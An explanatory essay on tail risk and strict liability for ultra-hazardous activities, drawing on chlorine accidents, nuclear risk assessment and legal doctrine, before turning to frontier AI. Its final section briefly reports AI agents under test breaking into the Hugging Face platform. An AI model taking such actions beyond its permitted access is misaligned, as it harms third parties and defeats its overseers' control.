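# Ultra-hazardous technologies and tail risk: how far the reasoning used for nuclear and chemical plants applies to AI

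## Hazard, risk and heavy tails

Some technologies, such as nuclear reactors, chemical plants, large dams and stores of explosives, rarely fail but can do immense harm when they do. Risk analysts have methods for estimating how often such failures will happen and how bad they will be, and courts have rules about who pays for the damage. The old term in American law for the most dangerous undertakings of this kind is "ultra-hazardous activities", meaning those that stay highly dangerous even when the people who run them take reasonable care.

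Researchers, lawyers and policymakers disagree about whether frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, belongs in this class. Some think it does, some think the comparison with reactors and chemical works exaggerates the danger of AI, and others think it understates the danger. Much of the disagreement concerns rare and very large losses, especially whether a small rise in the danger of a technology can produce a much larger rise in harm. That depends on how likely losses of different sizes are.

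### Hazard, exposure and risk

Safety specialists distinguish between "hazard" and "risk", which are near synonyms in everyday speech. A hazard is a source of possible harm. Exposure means the people, property or systems that a hazard can reach, or the number of occasions when it can strike. Risk means the possible losses from an activity together with their probabilities. The Swedish Chemicals Agency, in *Hazard and risk assessment of chemicals*, summarizes risk as hazard times exposure.

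A tank of chlorine in Spokane, Washington, illustrates all three terms. According to the Washington Court of Appeals in *Schuck v. Beck* (2021), the sealed tank had sat for about eighteen years on a property used partly as a junkyard. Chlorine attacks the eyes, skin and lungs. At 30 parts per million in air it causes coughing and vomiting, at 60 it damages the lungs, and at 1,000 a few deep breaths can kill. These properties never changed, but the gas could not reach anyone while the tank stayed sealed. In 2015 an auctioneer bought the contents of the yard, and a recycler working with him sent the tank to a scrap facility with a load of scrap iron. A machine for chopping steel cut the tank open there, and the gas spread across the site and killed the crane operator.

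Moving the chlorine to the scrap facility in Spokane raised the risk in two ways, though the chlorine itself had not changed. The move raised exposure, because many people worked there. It also raised the hazard, which here means how likely or how strong the harmful event is, by making a release far more likely. Either change can raise risk on its own.

Duffus and Worth, in training material from the International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry, conclude from the formula that there is no risk without exposure, however dangerous the chemical, and that a mild hazard people meet often can carry as much risk as a severe one they seldom meet. They write risk as a *function* of hazard times exposure, which is safer than a plain product because harm can rise faster than exposure. Doubling the chlorine in the air from 30 to 60 parts per million takes a worker from coughing to lung damage, which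 most people would consider more than twice the harm.

*On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981), which risk analysts still use as a starting point, expresses risk as hazard divided by safeguards. Its example is the ocean, which is the same hazard to everyone but a great risk to someone in a rowboat and a small one to a passenger on the liner *Queen Elizabeth*. More safeguards can make a risk as small as one likes, but never zero. The paper counts simple awareness of a hazard as a safeguard. The Spokane case supports this, because the auctioneer testified that he had never noticed the tank and would have told his crew to leave it alone if he had.

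### Expected loss and the exceedance curve

The simplest way to quantify a risk is to calculate the expected loss, which is the probability of each possible accident multiplied by the loss it would cause, summed over all the accidents. TU Delft's online textbook chapter *Definition of Risk* uses probabilities per year and losses in euros, which gives an expected loss in euros per year.

Take an imaginary plant with three kinds of accident:

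| Accident | Frequency per year | Loss (€ million) | Expected loss per year (€ million) | Frequency of a loss at least this large |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leak | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1101 |
| Fire | 0.01 | 20 | 0.2 | 0.0101 |
| Major release | 0.0001 | 5,000 | 0.5 | 0.0001 |

The expected loss is €0.8 million a year, and the major release accounts for five-eighths of it, although it is expected only once in ten thousand years. Past losses would be a poor guide to this plant's risk, because about 99.5% of fifty-year records would contain no major release and would show an average loss of around €0.3 million a year.

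Kaplan and Garrick thought the common definition of risk as "probability times consequence" misleading, because it equates a rare disaster with a frequent nuisance whenever the two products match. A neighbouring plant that lost €0.8 million every year would have the same expected loss as the imaginary one, but nobody would regulate or insure the two in the same way. Kaplan and Garrick proposed asking what can go wrong, how likely it is and what the consequences would be. They defined risk as the whole list of resulting scenarios, each with its probability and damage.

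Kaplan and Garrick then turned the list into a graph. The analyst sorts the scenarios by damage, starts with the worst, and adds up the probabilities on the way back to the mildest. The last column of the table shows these totals for the imaginary plant. The totals form a descending staircase when plotted against the size of the loss, and Kaplan and Garrick called a smooth line through the steps the risk curve. It is now usually called an exceedance curve, and it shows how often losses of at least a given size are expected. Because an analyst is usually unsure of the frequencies too, they held that a full statement of the risk needs a family of curves.

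More recently, Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, described risk in much the same way, as the chances that losses exceed different levels. She considers expected loss useful to someone who cares about average losses but insufficient for anyone who gives extra weight to the extremes. She also insists on including extreme losses in the calculation even when their probabilities look small. People who left out a rare scenario have sometimes defended themselves after a disaster by saying it was too unlikely to consider.

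Still, expected loss is the natural measure of total harm when an activity goes on for a long time or in many places, so the discussion below focuses on it.

### Thin and heavy tails

The tail of the exceedance curve is its far right, where losses are very large and very rare, and tail risk is the part of a risk that comes from these losses. (Writers on AI also use the term "black swans" for extreme events that are hard to predict, which Kolt takes from Nassim Taleb's work on financial crises.) A tail is thin if large losses become rare so quickly that they hardly affect the total, and heavy if they become rare so slowly that a few of them can make up most of it.

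The textbook heavy tail is the Pareto distribution, which bears the name of the economist Vilfredo Pareto. If X is the loss from one accident and m is the smallest loss the distribution covers, the chance that the loss exceeds some larger amount x is

P(X > x) = (m/x)^α

The tail exponent is written α (alpha), and the lower it is, the heavier the tail. A loss ten times as large is about 32 times as rare when α = 1.5, but only about 16 times as rare when α = 1.2. For a given α, this factor is the same at every scale, whether the loss rises from 10 to 100 or from 100,000 to a million.

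The mean, or expected loss per accident, is the area under the exceedance curve. For α above 1 it works out as

mean = α·m/(α − 1)

When α is 1 or less, the mean is infinite. Dividing the curve into tenfold ranges of loss (1 to 10, 10 to 100 and so on) shows why. With α = 1.5, each range adds about a third as much area as the one before, so the total soon settles. With α = 1.2, each range adds 63% as much, so the total settles slowly. With α = 1, every range adds the same area, so the total grows without limit.

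Actual losses have an upper limit, so when a model's mean is infinite, the average in practice depends on where that limit lies. With m = 1 and α = 0.8, the average is about 75 if losses are capped at a million and about 310 if they are capped at a billion. Estimating such an average therefore requires an estimate of the worst case, which no record of ordinary accidents will reveal.

With m still at 1, lowering the exponent from 1.5 to 1.2 doubles the expected loss, from 1.5/0.5 = 3 to 1.2/0.2 = 6. A loss above 1,000 becomes roughly eight times as likely, going from about 1 in 31,600 to about 1 in 4,000, and the share of the expected loss that comes from losses of that size rises from 3% to 25%. The median loss only moves from 1.6 to 1.8, so anyone watching everyday accidents would notice very little.

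The normal distribution, or bell curve, behaves very differently. Suppose yearly losses follow a bell curve with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation (sigma) of 1. The probability of a loss above 14, four sigma from the mean, is about 1 in 31,600, almost exactly the figure for the Pareto loss above 1,000. If the mean rises by half a standard deviation, to 10.5, then 14 is only three and a half sigma away, and a loss above it becomes about seven times as likely, with a probability of about 1 in 4,300.

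In relative terms, that is nearly the same jump as in the Pareto case, but the expected loss has gone up by only 5%. The average size of a loss above 14 was 14.23 before the shift and is 14.25 after it, so even in bad years the loss is barely above the threshold. A loss of 20, twice the old average, still has a probability of about one in 10^21.

How much a heavier tail raises the mean loss depends on the Pareto exponent, so it is too simple to call the normal distribution safe and the Pareto distribution dangerous. Lowering the exponent by the same 0.3 from a higher starting point, from 3.0 to 2.7, again makes a loss above 1,000 about eight times as likely, but it raises the mean only from 1.5 to 1.59.

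| | Normal, mean 10 to 10.5 | Pareto, α 1.5 to 1.2 | Pareto, α 3.0 to 2.7 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Extreme loss | above 14 | above 1,000 | above 1,000 |
| Its chance before | 1 in 31,600 | 1 in 31,600 | 1 in 1 billion |
| Its chance after | 1 in 4,300 | 1 in 4,000 | 1 in 126 million |
| Times as likely | 7.3 | 7.9 | 7.9 |
| Expected loss | 10 to 10.5 | 3 to 6 | 1.5 to 1.59 |
| Extreme losses' share of expected loss, before | 0.005% | 3% | 0.0001% |
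| The same share, after | 0.03% | 25% | 0.0008% |

Almost any shift in a distribution therefore produces a large relative change in probability somewhere far enough into the tail. We cannot infer much about total harm just from knowing that a disaster has become seven or eight times as likely. We also need to know what share of the expected loss the tail already carries. If that share is s, and extreme losses become k times as likely without becoming any larger, the expected loss grows by a fraction (k − 1)·s. For the bell curve, s is so small that a sevenfold rise in tail probability barely changes the expected loss. For the imaginary plant, where s is five-eighths, a sevenfold rise in the frequency of the major release would increase the expected loss from €0.8 million to €3.8 million a year.

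When the exponent falls from 1.5 to 1.2, the formula explains only part of the doubling in expected loss, because the extreme losses also grow. The average loss among those above 1,000 rises from 3,000 to 6,000. A modest change in the exponent can therefore do disproportionate damage, because extreme events become both more frequent and larger. By contrast, doubling the number of accidents without changing the distribution only doubles the expected loss. Determining whether a technology's losses have an exponent near 1.2 or near 3 requires measurement.

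### Where "ultra-hazardous" comes from

Courts faced the problem of rare and severe accidents long before analysts drew exceedance curves. The case law starts with *Rylands v Fletcher*, decided by the House of Lords in 1868. The owners of an English mill had an engineer and a contractor build them a reservoir above old mine shafts filled with soil and rubbish. The water broke through the shafts and ran along disused workings into a neighbour's coal mine. The mill owners had apparently played no part in the construction and knew of no weakness, but they lost. Lord Cairns adopted the lower court's rule that a person who brings onto his land something likely to do mischief if it escapes "must keep it in at his peril". Lawyers now call this strict liability, a duty to pay for harm one causes, whether or not one was careless. Cairns limited the rule to a "non-natural use" of land.

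The judges had reasons to take reservoirs seriously. Lord Bingham, giving the leading judgment in the House of Lords in *Transco plc v. Stockport Metropolitan Borough Council* (2003), pointed to two catastrophic reservoir bursts, in 1852 and 1864, that they must have had in mind. Under his modern restatement of the rule, the defendant must have done something out of the ordinary that creates an exceptionally high risk of danger if there is an escape, "however unlikely an escape may have been thought to be". The test is therefore how bad the accident would be if it happened, and a very low probability is no defence. The council in *Transco* still won, because a water pipe serving a block of 66 flats was neither exceptionally dangerous nor unusual. Bingham also limited the rule to protecting interests in land, so on his view nobody can use it to claim for death or injury. He doubted that more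 than a handful of claimants, if any, had won on the rule alone in the previous sixty years.

American courts were divided over *Rylands*, but for decades they held blasters liable without proof of fault. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars that publishes summaries of the law known as Restatements, brought the word "ultra-hazardous" into general use. Its first Restatement of Torts, in 1938, applied strict liability to any "ultra-hazardous" activity, which it defined as one that involves a risk of serious harm that "cannot be eliminated by the exercise of the utmost care" and is not "a matter of common usage".

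The second Restatement, in 1977, changed the name to "abnormally dangerous" and replaced the definition with six factors for a judge to weigh:

- a high degree of risk of some harm
- the likelihood that the harm will be great
- the inability to eliminate the risk by reasonable care
- how far the activity is from common usage
- its inappropriateness to the place
- how far its dangers outweigh its value to the community

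The Supreme Court of Alaska soon compared the old approach with the new in *Yukon Equipment v. Fireman's Fund Ins. Co* (1978). Thieves had set off about 80,000 pounds of explosives in a storage magazine outside Anchorage, apparently to hide an earlier theft, and the blast damaged buildings two miles away. The court thought the six factors would probably have made the operators liable, but declined to use them for explosives. The judges considered weighing the degree of risk and the suitability of the place too similar to an inquiry into negligence, and a century of decisions had already settled liability for explosives. The court also rejected the operators' defence that criminals had caused the explosion, because thieves had broken into their magazines at least six times before.

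The current test, in the third Restatement, again has two parts. In the text reproduced by Lewis & Clark Law School, an activity is abnormally dangerous if it creates "a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm" even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and if it "is not one of common usage". Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, wants courts to treat frontier AI as meeting this test. The first definition, from 1938, required a danger that the *utmost* care could not remove, but now it is enough that a highly significant risk remains despite *reasonable* care. The word "ultrahazardous" survives in some places, including the Illinois Courts' model jury instruction *Ultrahazardous Activities*.

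Both parts of the test leave room for argument. Courts have disagreed even about how much danger remains when chlorine is handled with reasonable care. An Indiana court held that making chlorine bleach is not abnormally dangerous, because reasonable care can make it safe. In the Spokane case, the Washington Court of Appeals, which still applies the six factors of 1977, held the auctioneer strictly liable. It stressed that liability attaches to an activity, not a substance, and much then depended on how the judges described the activity. "Handling a chlorine tank" sounds manageable, but the majority's description was closer to sending a tank with chlorine in it to a busy site for chopping. A dissenting judge objected that this description included an unintended result of the activity.

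*The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities* (Shavell, 2018) argues that American law should stop requiring an activity to be uncommon before strict liability applies. According to Shavell, the advisers to the 1938 Restatement invented this requirement without support in earlier law, and no other country appears to have it. American courts also interpret "common" broadly. An activity counts as common if a large fraction of people engage in it, as with driving, or if a single company's operations are pervasive in a community, as with gas pipelines. Courts have at times found the transport of hazardous substances, the storage of petroleum products and the display of fireworks to be common. Shavell argues that if one person should be strictly liable for an activity that endangers the neighbours, the case for holding each person liable is no weaker when many people do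 the same thing. Under the American test, however, an activity can escape strict liability by becoming common.

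## How analysts judge nuclear and chemical plants

Serious accidents at nuclear and chemical plants are so rare that counting them gives a poor estimate of how often they will happen. Engineers therefore break an accident into smaller failures that occur often enough to count, such as a valve sticking or a pump failing to start, and calculate how often those failures would coincide. Nuclear engineers call this method probabilistic risk assessment or probabilistic safety assessment, and chemical engineers usually call it quantified risk assessment. It applies Kaplan and Garrick's idea of risk as a list of scenarios. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reports that a few researchers have begun adapting such methods from nuclear power and aviation to frontier AI.

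### A split hose at a small plant

An analyst assessing a small plant that receives chlorine by road tanker would begin with an initiating event, a fault that would lead to harm if nothing stopped it. In this example, the event is a split in the hose between the tanker and the storage tank, which happens about once in ten years. Three safeguards protect the workers and the nearby town. A valve shuts automatically when detectors sense gas. If the valve fails, an operator can stop the flow from the control room. If that fails too, a scrubber draws the air out of the unloading shed and absorbs the chlorine. Each safeguard fails about once in every 100 times it is needed. Engineers call this layering "defence in depth", and it is meant to ensure that no single failure can cause the accident.

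Analysts use a fault tree to calculate a failure probability such as 1 in 100. They start from the failure, here a valve that does not shut, and work back to its causes. The valve will not shut if it sticks (a chance of 0.006), if its control circuit fails (0.003) or if both gas detectors are not working. Each detector is not working 3% of the time, so the chance that both are not working is 0.03 × 0.03, or 0.0009. Any one of these causes is enough, so the analysts add the three figures and get 0.0099, or about 1 in 100.

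An event tree starts with the split hose and branches at each safeguard, depending on whether the safeguard works. The analyst multiplies the frequency of the split by the probabilities along each path to get the frequency of each outcome. The analyst then estimates the consequences, which in a real study requires models of the wind, the gas and the people in its path. Suppose gas trapped in the shed kills two workers and a cloud over the town kills 100 people.

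| After the hose splits | Frequency per year | Deaths |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Valve shuts | 0.099 | 0 |
| Valve fails, operator stops the flow | 0.00099 | 0 |
| Valve and operator fail, scrubber works | 0.0000099 | 2 |
| All three fail | 0.0000001 | 100 |

Adding the frequencies from the bottom row upwards gives the exceedance curve. On these figures, the plant should have an accident that kills anybody about once in 100,000 years, and one that kills 100 or more people once in ten million years.

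Real assessments follow the same steps on a much larger scale. The model for the Leibstadt nuclear plant in Switzerland has more than 200 initiating events, 4,260 fault trees, 309 event trees and over 10,000 pages of documentation (Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues, *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power*, 2018). Nuclear analysts divide the work into three levels. Level 1 estimates how often the reactor core will be damaged, Level 2 estimates how often radioactive material will then escape from the building, and Level 3 estimates how the escape will affect health and property.

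Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues think the method works better for comparing designs than for estimating a plant's absolute risk, partly because nobody can prove that the list of accident sequences is complete. Of the significant near misses at US reactors between 2000 and 2010, 30% followed sequences missing from the regulator's models.

### When safeguards fail together

The figure of one in ten million years depends on multiplying three failure probabilities of 0.01, which is valid only if the safeguards fail independently. In practice they share power supplies and maintenance crews. A power cut could disable both the valve's control circuit and the scrubber's fans, and a crew that makes a mistake on one device may repeat it on the next. Engineers call a single fault that disables several safeguards a common-cause failure.

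A simple way to allow for shared causes of failure is to assume that they account for some fraction of each safeguard's failures and disable all three at once. If that fraction is 5% and each safeguard has a 0.01 chance of failing, the probability of a shared failure is 0.05 × 0.01, or 0.0005. The chance that the remaining, independent failures coincide is 0.0095³, which is less than one in a million. The chance that all three safeguards fail is therefore about five in 10,000, some 500 times the original figure of one in a million. The expected frequency of a gas release that reaches the town rises to once in 20,000 years.

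The shared cause also changes the shape of the exceedance curve. The share of fatal accidents that would reach the town rises from 1% with independent safeguards to 85% with the shared cause. Expected deaths rise from 0.00003 a year to 0.005, about 170 times as many, even though the hose splits no more often and each safeguard, tested alone, still fails 1 time in 100.

A fourth safeguard with the same weakness would do almost nothing to prevent the worst accident, because a single cause would disable all four. One with its own power supply and maintenance crew would make that accident about 100 times rarer.

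The Bhopal disaster shows that real safeguards can be far from independent. In December 1984 water entered a tank of methyl isocyanate, a highly toxic liquid, at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, owned by a subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide. The reaction released roughly 40 tonnes of gas over the city. The plant had a refrigeration unit to keep the tank cool, a scrubber to neutralize escaping gas and a flare tower to burn it. But managers had switched off the refrigeration months earlier, the scrubber was on standby, and the flare was out of service because workers had removed a section of its pipe. The official count of immediate deaths was 2,259, and estimates of the eventual toll are far higher.

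Those three devices had a common cause of failure, because the plant was losing money and managers were cutting back on maintenance and staff. Multiplying the devices' failure rates would have missed this and given a tiny number. Analysts do try to include common causes, and the Leibstadt model has 350 groups of components that might fail together. But Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues report that practice varies a great deal between countries, and that the results depend heavily on how analysts treat common causes, human error and outside events such as floods.

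### Deciding how much risk is tolerable

Analysts usually judge reactors by the frequency of core damage. Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues give the international guideline as no more than 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year for old plants and 1 in 100,000 for new ones, with large early releases of radioactivity perhaps ten times rarer. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1986 safety goals instead limit the risk to the public. Under these goals, a reactor should add no more than 0.1% to a neighbour's risk of dying promptly in an accident, and no more than 0.1% to their risk of dying of cancer.

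Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), applies one framework to all kinds of hazardous work, which it sets out in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). HSE treats a yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 for a worker, or 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public, as normally unacceptable whatever the benefits. It treats a yearly risk below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Between these levels, people will tolerate a risk for the sake of its benefits if the operator keeps it "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP).

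Under ALARP, an operator must adopt a reasonable safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for major chemical sites and since withdrawn, valued preventing one death at about £1.65 million in 2008. It mentioned a suggestion that costs could be up to ten times the benefit before becoming grossly disproportionate, with higher multiples for higher risks.

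Suppose the chlorine works could give its scrubber a separate power supply and maintenance crew for £500,000. If 5% of failures have a common cause, the change would prevent about 0.0049 deaths a year, a benefit worth some £200,000 over 25 years. An inspector could well insist on the change even though it costs two and a half times the benefit. If the safeguards were already independent, preventing all the deaths expected at the plant would be worth less than £50 a year, and no inspector could demand the work. The operator's legal duty therefore depends on an estimate of how often safeguards fail together, one of the hardest numbers in the assessment to measure.

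These limits on individual risk do not distinguish between 100 separate deaths and one accident that kills 100 people. To limit accidents that kill many people at once, regulators draw a line on the exceedance curve. HSE considers the risk from a major industrial site intolerable if the estimated frequency of an accident that kills 50 or more people is above 1 in 5,000 a year. The figure comes from Canvey Island, on the Thames, where ministers judged the risk from a cluster of industrial installations to be just tolerable after improvements. HSE says the criterion may not be valid for very different hazards, such as burst dams and crushes in sports stadiums, and the same caution would apply to using it for AI.

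HSE's guidance for chemical sites extends the Canvey point into a line on which an accident that kills ten times as many people must be ten times less likely. On the former Dutch line, it had to be a hundred times less likely. Staatsblad (2013), the Netherlands' official gazette, gives the values for routes that carry dangerous goods as 1 in 10,000 a year for accidents that kill ten or more people and 1 in a million a year for those that kill 100 or more. The line for fixed plants had the same slope but started at 1 in 100,000 a year.

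| Deaths in one accident, at least | UK limit, per year | Former Dutch value for plants, per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1 billion |

The two lines had different legal force. HSE's marks the limit of what it will tolerate, while the Dutch one was a reference value that local authorities had to weigh in their decisions. Still, for 100 deaths, the British limit is 1,000 times the Dutch line. With independent safeguards, the chlorine works is exactly on the Dutch line. With a 5% common cause, its risk is 500 times that line but half the British limit.

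The slope of each line corresponds to a tail exponent, which is 1 for the British line and 2 for the Dutch. If a plant followed the British line at every size of accident, each tenfold range of deaths would add the same amount to the expected total. If it followed the Dutch line, each range would add a tenth as much as the one before. The British line gives each death the same weight, however many others die at the same time, whereas the Dutch line gives large disasters extra weight.

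Neither country has stuck closely to its line. In its chemical-site guidance, HSE says that research had questioned giving explicit extra weight to large accidents, and that it prefers to guide ALARP judgments by expected deaths. It also says that inspectors did not at that time enforce improvements where the only concern was the risk of a multiple-death accident. HSE's web page on *Reducing risks, protecting people*, updated in 2024, still presents the wider framework as the one its inspectors use. The Dutch dropped the curve in a new environmental law, which took effect for plant safety on 1 January 2024, according to Post (2023) in *Modernisering omgevingsveiligheid*. Planners instead map the areas that a fire, an explosion or a toxic cloud could reach, as NIPV's *Impact van de omgevingswet op externe veiligheid* describes.

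### Predictions and meltdowns

The first full assessment of a nuclear plant was the *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975, which the nuclear engineer Norman Rasmussen led for the US government. It put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, and its summary compared the danger from 100 reactors with that from meteorites. In 1978 a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis endorsed the method but found that Rasmussen's team had greatly understated the uncertainty in the results. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew its support for the summary in January 1979.

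Two months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost cooling water through a relief valve that had stuck open. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling. About half the core melted, though little radiation escaped. Critics had doubted the study's low risk estimates, and now a core had melted within a few years of its publication. But Rasmussen's team had found that small leaks and operator errors contributed more to the risk than the huge pipe breaks that had preoccupied regulators, and the accident fitted that finding. Afterwards, the industry built risk models for individual plants.

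At Chernobyl in 1986, operators switched off safety systems for a test, and the reactor, which had an unstable design, went out of control. At Fukushima Daiichi in 2011, an earthquake cut the plant off from the grid, the tsunami that followed flooded its backup generators, and three cores melted. The neighbouring Fukushima Daini plant went through the same earthquake and tsunami, but one of its four outside power lines survived, and its staff prevented a meltdown.

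These accidents allow a rough check on the assessments. By 2018 the world's reactors had run for about 15,000 reactor-years. Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues calculate that at a frequency of 1 in 100,000 reactor-years, the expected number of core-damage accidents over that period would be 0.15, with an 86% chance of none. They count five (Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and three reactors at Fukushima), or about 1 in 3,000 reactor-years.

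At the older plants' limit of 1 in 10,000, the chance of five or more accidents would have been about 2%. But one wave caused all three Fukushima meltdowns. If they count as a single accident, the total is three, and the chance of three or more is about 19%. The record is therefore consistent with a historical average of 1 in 10,000, but it rules out 1 in 100,000, because the chance of three or more accidents would then have been 1 in 2,000.

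The answer also depends on what counts as a core melt. *Nuclear accidents and risk assessments*, from the anti-nuclear campaign group WISE International, reports 23 such accidents and attributes 17 of them to human error.

A historical average is a poor guide to the risk at today's plants if safety has improved. Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues used near misses to measure how the risk has changed. They estimated the chance that each near miss would have ended in core damage, so an incident with a 1-in-100 chance counts as a hundredth of a core-damage accident. They then added up these fractions and divided by the number of reactor-years. For the United States, the resulting rate fell by about a factor of 100 after Three Mile Island and has averaged roughly 1 in 17,000 per reactor-year since 1980.

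That is good evidence of learning, and it broadly supports the industry's own estimates. But near misses provide little information about events the designers did not plan for. For Japan, South Korea and India together, the same method gives about 1 in 7,000 without the events of 2011, which would have reassured an analyst in 2010. Including those events raises the estimate to about 1 in 740.

### The cost of nuclear accidents

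Analysts need to estimate how severe accidents are as well as how often they happen. In *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015) fitted distributions to past losses, as an insurer would, instead of assessing plants component by component. They collected events from the whole nuclear fuel cycle, including mines and reprocessing plants, that had killed somebody or caused at least $50,000 of damage. The cost of each event includes clean-up, evacuation, lost output, fines and $6 million for every death. Their first dataset had 174 events. The dataset in their later summary, *Reassessing the safety of nuclear power* (2016), had 216, of which 104 cost $20 million or more. They fitted the tail to events above that threshold because records of smaller ones are incomplete.

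Accidents of this size became much less frequent between the 1970s and the late 1980s, and since then there has been about one a year worldwide. The median cost fell from $283 million before 1980 to $77 million after, but the tail of the distribution, which had been fairly thin, became extremely heavy. Its exponent is about 0.55, so a loss ten times as large is only about three and a half times as rare. The ten costliest events account for about 94% of all losses in the 2016 data.

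Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette suspect that reforms after Three Mile Island suppressed moderate accidents without preventing extreme ones. They add that the industry probably began to report more small events, which would lower the median even if safety had not changed. The shift towards rarer and larger losses is plausible, but the evidence is limited because the tail since 1980 is estimated from only 59 events, and Chernobyl and Fukushima dominate the cost.

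With an exponent this low, the expected loss depends on the worst case. If no accident can cost more than Fukushima, which the study puts at $166 billion, the expected loss is about $1.5 billion a year worldwide. If the worst case is ten times larger, the expected loss is about $5.5 billion a year. The team points out that New York and Zurich are both fairly close to reactors, and that an accident that made either city uninhabitable could cost tens of trillions of dollars. Insurers cap their liability well below such sums, so governments and victims would bear the rest.

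The study's best-known claim is that the worst accidents are "dragon kings", outliers too large even for the heavy-tailed distribution that fits the others. The evidence is clearest for radiation. On a logarithmic scale of the amount released, most accidents score below 5, but Chernobyl, Fukushima, Three Mile Island and the 1957 explosion at Kyshtym in the Soviet Union all score between 7 and 8, with none in between. A release that passes a certain size may set off further failures that make it much larger.

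A statistical test favoured a separate group of outliers, with a p-value of 0.04, but the tail contained only 15 accidents, including those four. For costs, the p-value was around 0.1, which is weak evidence. *Multiple Outlier Detection in Samples with Exponential & Pareto Tails* (Wheatley and Sornette, 2015) warns that such tests are highly sensitive to the distribution the analyst assumes for the ordinary events. The existence of dragon kings is best treated as a hypothesis with some support.

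The 2015 version gave a 50% chance of another accident as costly as Fukushima within 50 years. The published version, *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2017), put the period at 60 to 150 years, without accounting for any improvements made since Fukushima. "We have found that the risk level for nuclear power is extremely high," Wheatley said in a University of Sussex news article.

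The 2015 paper reports objections from specialists in probabilistic assessment. They argued that many published assessments cover only normal operation or faults that start inside the plant, so it is unfair to compare them with a worldwide record that includes accidents caused by tsunamis. They also argued that past accidents may not represent present plants, because reactors differ and operators fix the weaknesses that each accident exposes. The team replied that insurers face the same difficulty with every client who learns from experience, and still find stable patterns.

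Two members of the team, Wheatley and Sornette, later reached a milder conclusion in the 2018 study of near misses, which they wrote with Wolfgang Kröger and an engineer from the Leibstadt plant. Assuming one core-damage accident per 10,000 reactor-years and an average cost of $100 billion per accident, they put the expected cost at $10 million per reactor-year, or about 0.1 cents per kilowatt-hour. That is similar to the accident costs of wind and solar power and several times smaller than those of fossil fuels. In *Comprehensive empirical assessment of nuclear power risks* (2022), Ayoub and Sornette again found a Pareto distribution with dragon kings. They attributed 95% of the risk to factors outside the plant and calculated that new designs that dealt with those factors could reduce Fukushima-scale accidents to about one every 300 years worldwide.

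The two approaches differ less on frequency than the quotation from Sussex suggests. A 50% chance in 60 to 150 years means one Fukushima-sized loss every 87 to 216 years on average. With the study's assumed 388 reactors, that is one per 34,000 to 84,000 reactor-years, or one to three times the guideline frequency for large releases from older plants. Cost is more uncertain, because the 2018 estimate relies on an average cost per accident, and with a tail exponent near 0.55 that average depends on a worst case that nobody has observed.

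### Are some accidents normal?

The sociologist Charles Perrow thought better calculation would not solve the problem. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), which grew out of his work on the Three Mile Island accident, he classified technologies by two properties. A system is complex if its parts can affect one another in ways that its designers did not foresee and its operators cannot see. It is tightly coupled if each step follows quickly from the last, with little slack to stop and think. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so a mistake rarely spreads far, whereas a nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled. Perrow argued that in a system with both properties, small failures will sooner or later combine into a serious accident. He called such accidents "normal" because they follow from the system's structure, even if they are rare. He thought society should abandon nuclear power.

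Perrow also argued that extra safety devices can make a plant more dangerous because they add complexity. Suppose engineers at the chlorine works add a fourth safeguard that shares the weakness of the others, and the extra wiring raises the common-cause share of failures from 5% to 6%. The chance that every safeguard fails then rises from about five in 10,000 to six in 10,000, even though the new device works as designed.

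Perrow's theory does not explain every disaster. He did not class Bhopal as a normal accident, because ordinary neglect was enough to explain it. The theory is also hard to test, because he gave no way to measure complexity or coupling, and no number of safe years would disprove a claim that an accident will happen eventually.

A group at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, studied what they called high-reliability organizations, which seemed to contradict Perrow's prediction. They observed aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear power plant, where people ran complex and tightly coupled operations for years with very few serious failures. On a carrier, even the lowest-ranking sailor on the flight deck can halt landings if they see something wrong. Crews train constantly, several people check the same task, and in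 busy periods decisions pass from senior officers to whoever knows most about the problem. In risk-assessment terms, these habits reduce the share of failures with a common cause, because people notice a problem before it has disabled every safeguard.

The cases are biased because the researchers chose organizations with good records, and the Berkeley group did not claim that their methods would work everywhere. Carrier crews also get more practice than crews in most hazardous industries, with thousands of landings a year and immediate feedback on mistakes. A reactor crew may never see a core begin to melt outside a simulator.

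The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of American nuclear weapons. He had expected the record to favour the high-reliability view, because no weapon had ever gone off by accident. Instead he found a long series of near misses, some of which safety measures had caused. In 1968, for example, the Air Force kept a bomber circling near its early-warning radar at Thule, in Greenland, so that the crew could tell whether the radar had failed or the Soviets had attacked it. The bomber caught fire and crashed a few miles from the base with four hydrogen bombs on board.

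## The case for treating frontier AI as ultra-hazardous

The crews and commanders in these studies had years of practice with dangerous machinery. In 2026 several writers argued that AI companies were building something just as dangerous without that experience. Many of them were reacting to events in July, when OpenAI agents under test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Their case rests on four premises:

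- The worst outcomes are grave.
- Reasonable care does not remove the risk.
- Most of the people harmed are third parties, who neither run the models nor buy them.
- A few companies create the risk and profit from it.

If all four hold, the care a company ordinarily takes to keep its customers and avoid lawsuits is not enough.

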